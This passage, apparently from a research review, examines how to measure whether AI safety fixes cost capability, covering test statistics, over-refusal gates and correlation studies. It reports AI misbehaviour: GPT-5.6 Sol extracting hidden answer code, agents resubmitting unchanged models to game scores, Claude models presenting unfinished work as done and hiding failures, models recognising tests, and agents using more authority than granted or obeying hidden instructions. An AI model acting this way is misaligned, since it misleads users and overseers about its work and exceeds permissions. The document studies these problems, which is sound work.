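The standard error describes how much the measured loss would vary by chance if the developer drew new questions. The number of questions needed for each model is roughly:

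(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.02² ≈ 6,500

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a fix that actually lowers performance by 2 points. The 0.842 gives a harmless fix an 80% chance of passing (80% power).

A capability gate, such as the one for automated researchers in the next section, can use a non-inferiority test or simply compare the measured loss with the margin. The simple comparison is unreliable on small tests. If a fix actually lowers performance by 5 points, developers testing each model on 200 separate questions would still measure a loss of 2 points or less about a quarter of the time.

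### Using the same questions

Developers can reduce the number of questions they need by giving both models the same ones and comparing their answers question by question. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard method for such comparisons. The test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't affect the difference in accuracy.

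Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 1,000 questions, and only the old model is right on 60 while only the new model is right on 40. The new model's score is 2 points lower. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points if the developer treats the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, but about 2 points if the developer compares the models' answers question by question.

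The table gives the approximate number of questions each model must answer to rule out a 2-point loss, with the same error rates as before. The paired figures assume that on 10% of the questions, exactly one of the models is right.

| True effect of the fix | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 point | 2,900 | 700 |
| No change | 6,500 | 1,550 |
| Loses 1 point | 26,000 | 6,200 |

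To show a joint improvement, the developer has to rule out zero change as well as a loss. If the true gain is 2 points, this takes about as many questions as the middle row, because the true effect is again 2 points from the value to rule out.

Having the models answer each question several times also helps, since a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, notes that this variation can exceed the reported gap between two models. In an example with 198 questions, as many as in GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that ten answers per question reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. However, extra answers cannot make up for too few questions, because the chosen questions may happen to favour one model.

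Some tests contain less information than their number of questions suggests. DROP, one of the reading tests on which InstructGPT lost performance, asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get them all wrong. When Miller accounted for this on real results, the standard error was about three times as large as under the assumption that the questions were independent.

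### Many tests and many fixes

If a developer runs ten independent capability tests on a fix that has no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant change at the usual 5% threshold. If the fix instead has to pass ten independent non-inferiority tests, each with 80% power, a harmless fix would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. Roughly doubling the number of questions in each test would raise this to about 80%.

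Averaging the test results avoids some of this difficulty but can hide a serious loss in one skill. The developer can instead name the most important skills in advance, set a margin for each, and use the other results to decide what to test further.

Comparing several candidate fixes creates similar risks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed six models on 1,497 shared questions and recommends comparing results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons. In a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after such a correction. The best score among many candidates is also likely to be partly luck, so a developer should test the chosen fix again on new questions.

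### Repeating the training

Testing two models on more questions measures those two models better, but it does not remove the chance differences between training runs that complicated OpenAI's trait study.

Suppose scores from repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between one run with the fix and one without it would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, even if the test had unlimited questions. Ruling out a 2-point loss with 80% power would take about seven runs of each kind.

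Developers can afford to repeat training runs on small models, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. They can also take one partly trained large model and continue its training in several ways, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The resulting models share their earlier training, which removes some of the variation between them and much of the cost. But this method can test only changes made after the split, and each continuation still needs to be repeated.

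Safety measurements need the same care, especially for rare behaviour. If a model never misbehaves in 150 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 2%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model to estimate the noise in the measurement. Kaplan also recommends that when a test finds no change, developers state how large a change it could have missed.

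### How cheating distorts capability scores

A precise measurement is not much use if the score includes cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

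- When it counted cheating as failure, its usual method, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- When it discarded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours.

METR considers none of these ways of scoring cheating robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Long tasks were already scarce, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

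The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both if cheating counted as success.

The scoring rule can make a remedy appear to improve or reduce a model's ability when it has done neither. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 tasks honestly and solves 35. It cheats successfully on the other 40, but could have solved 15 of them honestly, so it could solve 50 of the 100 tasks without cheating. A safety fix then stops all the cheating without changing the model's skill.

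| How the evaluator treats cheating | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As success | 75 | 50 | −25 |
| As failure | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| Discards the attempt | 58 | 50 | −8 |

Counting cheating as failure is a reasonable way to discourage it, but in this example it makes an improvement in conduct alone look like an improvement in both conduct and ability. To measure ability, the developer should rerun both models on the affected tasks with the loopholes closed. Changing the instructions may also help, since METR thinks the wording of its tasks influenced how often the model cheated, but the developer should then use the new wording for both models.

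### Refusals and broken answers

Refusals can distort a comparison in a similar way. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before a safety fix. Afterwards, it refuses 50 questions and gets 680 of the other 950 right. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 68% if refusals count as errors, but rises to 71.6% if the developer leaves them out. That rise may occur only because the refused questions were harder than the rest.

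The developer should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered, as OpenAI did in its trait study, helps but may leave out the most revealing questions. A separate over-refusal test can show how much less useful the fix has made the model.

A model can also appear safer because its answers no longer make sense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that fine-tuning sometimes produces incoherent text, which automated judges cannot assess reliably. The conclusions also changed depending on the safety test and judge. Developers therefore need capability measurements to interpret a safety result, even if they are not trying to show a capability gain. As a quick extra check, they can also read a random sample of answers from the original and fine-tuned models.

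### Models that recognise tests

Even a fair and precise test may fail to predict how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

A model may behave worse when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how badly these models would behave in a real system, although the original incidents show that a model can mistake a real system for a simulation.

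Developers can check whether a model's recognition of tests affects their results by comparing its answers to questions that look more and less like tests. Kaplan did this after fine-tuning small models on harmful medical or financial advice. The models' answers changed at least as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, so he found no sign that test recognition had affected the results, though he could not rule it out. He also cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently during tests. They then adjusted its internal activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users.

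The evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan cites another study, by Knecht and colleagues, that found reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so this comparison is only a partial check.

Kaplan's results show that ordinary settings can also hide a change. Qwen3.5-9B behaved normally when it reasoned before answering, even if up to three quarters of the medical advice in its fine-tuning data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the share of harmful advice increased. So a developer should test a fix with reasoning both on and off, and in any other settings that users can change.

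Data from real use can reveal problems that no test anticipated. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose misbehaviour from users' responses to a model. A developer could then compare how often users make a particular kind of complaint before and after a fix. But users' tasks may change over the same period, so the developer would ideally assign users at random to the old or new version. Monitoring users' responses is also likely to miss misbehaviour that they enjoy, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

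## How often do safety and performance improve together?

Some researchers fix a misbehaviour in one model and measure its safety and performance before and after. Others compare many models and check whether the more capable ones also score as safer. Only the before-and-after studies show what a fix does, and most of them test a few methods, usually the researchers' own. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on far more methods, which AI agents designed and tested.

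### Ten kinds of misbehaviour, 1,601 methods

The three researchers, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, chose ten kinds of misbehaviour and, for each, a small open model with a lot of room to improve. Five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, write a short description of a training method, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A monitor checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or answers written by a stronger model, so the improvement had to come from the method.

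Three to five safety tests covered each problem. On each test, Chen and colleagues calculated:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, so a weak result on one test lowers the overall score, and no improvement on one test makes it zero. The best method for sycophancy closed 67.7% of the gap on one test and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was 26.4%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

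The table shows the best method for each problem. Its last column gives the change on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Chen and colleagues give the five largest losses only as a range.

| Misbehaviour | Model | Safety gap closed (%) | Change on IFEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96 | Lower |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82 | −9.5 to −12 |
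| Obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79 | −9.5 to −12 |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) | Phi-4-mini | 67 | −9.5 to −12 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60 | Lower |
| Privacy violations | Phi-4-mini | 57 | −9.5 to −12 |
| Power-seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41 | Lower |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40 | −9.5 to −12 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39 | Lower |
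| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26 | Lower |

The safety gains were real improvements in behaviour, as far as Chen and colleagues could check. On a test the agents never saw, the top-ranked method beat the original model for all ten problems. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The fixed models did better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

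Using several tests at once was important. When agents worked on prompt injection with only one test, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests from the usual set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, where the model had become less safe.

### What the capability gate let through

Chen and colleagues tested each trained model's capability on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. They rejected a method if its model's 95% interval for any of the three scores lay entirely below the original model's interval.

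For the reported methods, MMLU scores stayed flat or rose in eight of ten cases, and GSM8K scores did so in seven. The GSM8K score fell by 10 points after the reward hacking fix and by 5 after the social bias fix. IFEval scores fell in all ten cases. With so few questions, the intervals overlap unless a score drops by roughly 11 to 13 points, so the gate catches large drops but passes smaller ones that many users would notice.

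This considerably qualifies the study's main claim. The abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", but according to an appendix, the gate cannot certify that they do. The blog version by Chen and colleagues uses "largely preserving", which is closer to the results.

Chance could explain any one of the IFEval losses, but it is unlikely to explain all ten. If the fixes had no effect on instruction following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The results are not independent, because they come from only five models and the same 200 questions, but even the probability of five out of five falling would be only 1 in 32. The true losses may be slightly larger than the measured ones, since the gate removed methods with unlucky capability scores.

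Instruction following may suffer because several of these fixes teach a model to disregard part of its prompt. A model that learns to ignore hidden instructions or pressure to lie may also ignore legitimate requests, such as a request to answer in under 100 words. To prevent this, the agent that designed the best method for reducing deception added examples in which the model obeys harmless formatting instructions, but the IFEval score still fell by at least 9.5 points. Recontextualisation, described earlier, also lowered IFEval scores.

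The losses occurred even though the agents were trying to avoid them. About 63% of the methods tried to protect general skills, for example by penalising drift from the original model or adding training on ordinary instructions. However, Chen and colleagues had no compute-matched baseline, so the safety methods may not have caused all of the losses.

None of the ten fixes improved scores on all three capability tests. On MMLU alone, up to eight may have improved both safety and capability, but "flat or higher" includes unchanged scores and increases too small to distinguish from chance.

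### How the human proposals did

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea and could not test or revise it.

Chen and colleagues mark the human ideas that failed the capability gate on a chart, but do not state how many failed. The only human idea for power-seeking would have closed 23% of the safety gap, but it scored zero because it failed the gate. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the gate and improved results on every safety test.

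The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each agent result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, with feedback after each one, so the comparison mostly shows how useful repeated attempts are.

### Larger models and over-refusal

In a further experiment, twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The safety scores came from Petri. The researchers added pass/fail checks for incoherent answers, signs that the model recognised the test, significant worsening on any of the ten behaviours, and more refusals of harmless requests. The safety scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and combine how many behaviours improved and by how much.

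| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Versions that passed every gate | 267 | 137 |
| Versions that failed on over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best safety score that passed | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best safety score overall | 48.0 | 54.4 |

For both models, every version that scored higher than the winner failed the over-refusal gate. The four highest-scoring versions of Qwen had also become significantly worse at GSM8K. The agents could more than double GLM's safety score, but only with a version that refused more.

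The gate was strict, though. Petri's judge rated over-refusal from 1 (none) to 10, and the rejected GLM version averaged 1.87, compared with 1.01 for the original model. Some developers might accept that increase for the extra safety, while others might prefer to keep looking for an equally safe method without the extra refusals, which Chen and colleagues think may exist.

The same thing happened when agents trained a small model against a single set of harmful requests, HarmBench. Methods that failed the over-refusal gate, which required the model to answer at least 58% of harmless requests, closed 80.1% of the safety gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In these experiments, the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell as low as 6%. A study without such a gate would probably have reported the larger safety gains, and MMLU might not have revealed the over-refusal.

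### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried their approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on this model and could create training data but not change the training method.

It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

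The two figures aren't fully comparable. Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve its score on this audit, and 65% is the best of its attempts, while Anthropic's own training has many aims that the audit doesn't measure. The researchers rejected solutions that increased over-refusal, but the results they report for this experiment are safety scores, so the experiment can't be counted as either a joint improvement or a trade-off.

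### The same agent on two models

An earlier system from the same fellowship programme, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had similar results on tests of knowledge. The agent starts from one example of misbehaviour and generates varied requests that might provoke the same behaviour, along with harmless requests that resemble them. It then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of this data and ordinary training data after each attempt.

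The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on tests that the agent had not written. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Sycophancy (lower is better) | Political neutrality (higher is better) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 45.7 | 52.9 | 31.5 |
| After the sycophancy fix | 42.0 | – | 52.4 | 33.5 |
| After the neutrality fix | – | 70.4 | 52.4 | 31.2 |

Both fixes clearly changed behaviour, but every change in capability was smaller than the margin of error of 2.3 to 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues had set the agent a 1% limit on capability losses, but tests with margins that wide cannot confirm that it stayed within the limit.

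The results on Llama-3.1-8B were very different. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on a random mixture of the data with the settings that had suited Qwen, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary data. But that left little training for reducing sycophancy, and the rate of sycophantic answers fell by only a little over 2 points. A method's alignment tax can therefore vary greatly between two models of about the same size. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing safety data into a model's general training from the start, which should make forgetting less likely.

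### Do more capable models score as safer?

If capability and safety usually rose together, more capable models might be expected to do better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this across dozens of models. Their title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Test the models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescale the results so that each benchmark has the same average and spread.
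2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. Its value for each model is that model's capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety test, then calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

For the 26 chat models in the study, the capability score captured 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks. The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. When there are n models and no ties, it is:

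correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the models differ by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and exactly opposite rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety test so that a higher score means a safer model.

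| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people would prefer | 78.7 |
| BBQ Disambiguated | Answers questions about social groups correctly when the text contains the answer | 76.8 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists disguised harmful requests | −31.4 |
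| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the text does not contain the answer | −37.3 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability benchmark was. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. With 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 39% in either direction to be statistically significant, so the result for BBQ Ambiguous is compatible with no relationship.

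The two halves of BBQ show that whether safety and performance improve together depends heavily on the test. Both halves concern social bias, but one mainly requires reading comprehension, which improves with capability. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction for ethics, where more capable models knew more about moral norms but did not behave better in the games or flatter users less. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how each test's scores relate to capability.

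### When one improvement looks like two

These correlations cast doubt on claims that a method improves both safety and capability. If a safety test mostly measures capability, anything that makes a model more capable will also make it look safer. A training method that raises scores on both MMLU and TruthfulQA may have produced a single gain in capability that both benchmarks measure.

Measures of calibration, which means how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, show how this can happen. One such measure is the Brier score, described earlier as part of a training reward, where lower is better. For a model that states the same confidence on every question, it can be split into two parts:

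Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is much better.

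Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and Brier score, and 20.1% between accuracy and a measure based only on calibration error. They accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on one model. But if a fix also changes the model's accuracy, a developer should report the calibration error separately.

### Evidence from newer models

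The 2024 correlations describe models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and newer results suggest that some of those correlations have changed. In 2024, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, but in the sycophancy study described earlier, Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggested answers far less often than Claude Sonnet 5. Two models from one company can't establish a new trend, but they show that a more capable model isn't necessarily more sycophantic.

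Other results give no sign that more capable models are safer. The developers of MASK, a 2025 test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, found that honesty did not improve with scale, according to one of the human proposals that Chen and colleagues reproduce. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable recent models, cheated unusually often in the METR tests described earlier. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the original 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a slightly worse average Petri score than the original 32-billion-parameter GLM model (6.54 compared with 6.20, where lower is safer).

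Treating safety as a single quantity may also be misleading. OpenAI found that alignment tests correlated only weakly with one another (mean correlation 0.107). If the relationship is roughly linear, a model's result on one test explains only about 1% of the variation in its result on another. Noise in the tests probably accounts for some of this, because random errors lower correlations. Even so, a good result on one alignment test seems to be a poor predictor of good results on the rest, so whether capable models look safer will depend on which tests a researcher chooses.

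### Why a correlation does not predict the effect of a fix

A correlation across models compares systems that differ in size, data, developer and amount of safety training. A fix changes one of them. The two can easily point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

| Model | Capability before → after the fix | Safety before → after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 → 38 | 50 → 60 |
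| Medium | 60 → 58 | 60 → 70 |
| Large | 80 → 78 | 70 → 80 |

More capable models are safer both before and after the fix, with a rank correlation of 100% each time. Yet the fix lowers every model's capability by 2 points. The correlation may exist because developers of larger models also spend more on safety training, or because size improves scores on both safety and capability tests. Neither explanation implies that making a model safer will make it more capable.

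A negative correlation between safety and performance doesn't rule out improving both. In 2024, more capable models were more sycophantic, but A3 reduced sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B with no clear effect on its knowledge scores. Similarly, OpenAI's trait training improved results on most behavioural evaluations at once, even though correlations between alignment tests were weak.

Correlations between safety and capability scores can help researchers decide which problems to work on. If scores on a safety test rise reliably with capability, developers will probably make progress on the problem anyway by building more capable models. Ren and colleagues recommend focusing on problems that are likely to persist or get worse. By that advice, the fixes most worth developing would often be for problems that general capability gains do least to solve.

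### The fixes side by side

The table lists the main interventions from this and earlier sections that have both a safety result and a capability result. In the last column, a positive number is a gain, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the alignment tax.

| Intervention | Compared with | Safety result | Capability result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on GPT-3 (InstructGPT) | GPT-3 | Made-up information fell from 41% to 21% | Higher on HellaSwag; lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation |
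| Easier problems and an improved judge, in simulated medical advice | Training without a detector | Reward hacking −23.2 points | No loss |
| Training on beneficial traits | Same compute without the trait data | +9.1 points on average across 53 evaluations | GPQA Diamond +4.7, SWE-Bench Pro +7.1 |
| Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI | Same model without the documents | Misaligned choices fell from 34% to 9% | −4 points on average |
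| Reward that does not penalise abstaining (Llama-3.1-8B, with documents) | Reward for right answers only | Wrong answers fell from 39.5% to 19.4% | Accuracy −3.7 points |
| Training to resist pressure (Llama-3.1-8B) | Model before the fix | Giving in fell by 25.9 to 41.9 points | First-answer accuracy −7.1 to +7.8 points |
| DirectRefusal (s1.1-32B) | Model before the fix | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% | −30.9 points on average |
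| Orthogonal gradient projection (Qwen2.5-7B) | Model before the fix | StrongReject rose from 44.8 to 97.1 | −1.9 points on average |
| *SAVeR²* (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) | Model before the fix | Safer at every size | +1.45, −0.68 and +0.49 points on average |
| *QA-LIGN* | Uncensored model | Safer | GSM8K +4.09% |
| Removing 30,000 preference examples (OLMo 2 7B) | Same training with the examples | Harmful answers −63% | No loss on GSM8K or IFEval |
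| Best methods from automated researchers (ten problems) | Model before the fix | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | MMLU flat or higher in eight cases, GSM8K in seven; IFEval lower in ten |
| A3, sycophancy (Qwen2.5-7B) | Model before the fix | Sycophancy fell from 68.0% to 42.0% | MMLU-Pro −0.5, GPQA +2.0 |

The percentage of rows with gains would be a poor measure of how often safety and performance improve together, partly because of selective publication. Researchers who invent a safety method have good reason to publish it if capability holds up, and may abandon it if the model gets much worse. There is also some incentive to publish dramatic losses, like the one from DirectRefusal, because they make interesting papers. Nobody knows how many fixes developers have tried without publishing the results.

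Researchers also tend to report the best of many attempts. If 150 methods have no effect and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of them will still appear about 5 points better than the original model. The automated researchers sometimes exploited this deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported result, but choosing the highest of many honest scores has a similar effect.

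The study's capability gate adds another kind of selection, because the researchers excluded every method that failed it. The winning methods therefore can't show how often safety methods damage capability. The pass rates for all attempts on the two larger models, 79% for GLM and 60% for Qwen, are more informative. But the agents could see the results of earlier attempts and adjust their methods, so even these rates don't describe safety training in general.

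The baselines also differ. The table lists the reward that does not penalise abstaining as a trade-off, but it would be a joint improvement compared with the model before any RL. Most other rows use the model before the fix as their baseline, so some of their gains and losses may come from the extra training.

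## Does the overlap extend to every safety goal?

The fixes compared above cover only goals that researchers have already tried to train into a model and measure. Whether the overlap extends to other goals matters for policy as well as research. If safer models are generally better products, competition will push developers towards safety even if they care little about it, but developers will need another reason to pursue any safety goal that reliably reduces performance or sales.

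### The case for a broad overlap

People rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who asks an assistant to shorten a report expects it to keep the main findings, and someone who asks it to speed up a program expects the program to still give the right results. A model that misses these expectations fails both at the task and at doing what its user intended. Users leave more decisions to the model on longer tasks, so understanding intent should become a larger part of capability. A company whose models misread intent will lose customers, so every developer has a commercial reason to invest in alignment.

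Those who expect a "negative alignment tax" argue that researchers should look for safety methods that also improve capability, because a developer who ignored such a method would fall behind. They don't claim that every safety method has this benefit. The major developers adopted RLHF largely because people preferred the resulting assistants, which supports the argument.

Some of the overlap comes from how people define alignment. The forum post *alignment and capabilities* points out that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a chess program that wins more games is better aligned, because its programmer wanted it to win. By that definition almost any improvement counts as alignment, so the overlap is little evidence about honesty or restraint. The post also gives a less trivial example. In 2018, a team at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to make AI systems safer, and debate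 also made image classification more accurate.

The popularity of RLHF is ambiguous evidence too. Developers can use it to train helpfulness and harmlessness together. Customers may be paying only for the helpfulness, in which case a company that left out the harmlessness data might sell just as much.

A model can also understand what people want without acting on it. *Safetywashing* found that more capable models knew more about moral norms but did not behave better. A model that understands its users well can use that skill to flatter them, and people seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update when OpenAI tested it with them. Competition rewards what customers notice and like, which can differ from what they would want if they knew more.

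A safety goal can therefore conflict with a model's ability, its scores, or its developer's revenue. Removing a skill reduces what the model can do. Stopping a model from cheating may lower its score without changing its skill. Making it less flattering may lose customers, at least for a while, even if its answers improve. Only a loss of ability is an alignment tax under the formula given at the start.

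### Work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes a conflict of the second kind in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks that a simple program could not check. The models skipped the harder parts, played down problems and presented unfinished work as complete.

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and in its summary, the model presented keeping that code as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said that it hadn't. Another time, a set-up script for some new computers failed with visible errors,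 and the model reported only that the job was done.

A simple example shows why training might teach this. Suppose a model completes eight parts of a ten-part task and claims to have completed all ten. A grader checks three parts at random, and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no gaps and 0 otherwise. The probability that it misses both gaps is:

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 0.47

Falsely claiming to have finished then gets an average score of 0.47, so an honest report of eight finished parts is the better choice only if it scores higher than that. If the grader checks six parts, the average score for the false claim falls to about 0.13. On a research question, a grader may be unable to tell whether any part is right, so checking more parts doesn't help much.

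Greenblatt thinks rewards of this kind are the main cause, but he is guessing from how the models behave. His evidence is his own experience, much of it from using the models at the limit of their abilities, and he accepts that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. Some readers who replied on the Redwood Research site reported similar behaviour. One had seen it in the same two models. Another described agents in the AI Village project that marked hacking exercises as complete without doing them, and used the chess program Stockfish in a tournament between agents. People with bad experiences are more likely to reply, so these accounts can't show how common the behaviour is.

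When a model oversells its work, honesty conflicts with its score rather than its capability. The model in the example can do eight parts whether or not it admits that the other two are unfinished, and the honest report is more useful because the user knows what remains. Customers who discover the gaps will be annoyed, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem. Greenblatt expects them to largely do so for work like his. He gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it will almost disappear.

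However, he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Customers can't easily punish a fault they can't detect, and a model that reports uncertainty may look worse than one that claims success. AI safety research includes many tasks like this. Companies could fix overselling in software engineering by collecting better labels for tasks they can verify, but that would do little for safety research.

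Having a second model review the first one's work helps but doesn't solve the problem. Greenblatt resolved about 80% of one fault and 50% of another by adapting prompts and reviews to them. The first model's account of its work sometimes misled the reviewers, and runs that cheated could look better to them while achieving less. Using the reviews as a reward might therefore train models to write more convincing accounts.

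### Restraint in agents

An agent is a model that can act, for instance by sending messages or deleting files. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that a safe action has to meet three conditions. Competence means that the action accomplishes what the user intended. Restraint means that it uses no more authority than the user granted, and resistance means that it doesn't carry out a malicious request or an instruction that someone has hidden in the agent's data. Their definition is:

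action alignment = competence AND restraint AND resistance

For example, a user might ask an agent to share one photo album with a colleague. The agent has one tool that shares an album and another that shares the whole account.

| What the agent does | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the album | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shares the whole account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refuses | No | Yes | Yes |
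| Shares the album, then obeys a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts | Yes | No | No |

Many safety tests record only whether a model refused malicious requests and complied with harmless ones, so an agent gets the same mark whether it shares the album or the whole account. According to a study that Li and Zhao cite, even models with no special safety training against attacks often choose the broader option. They used only the minimum necessary authority throughout in fewer than 15% of ordinary requests. The broader tool is often easier to use because narrow tools tend to require more details, such as a folder name.

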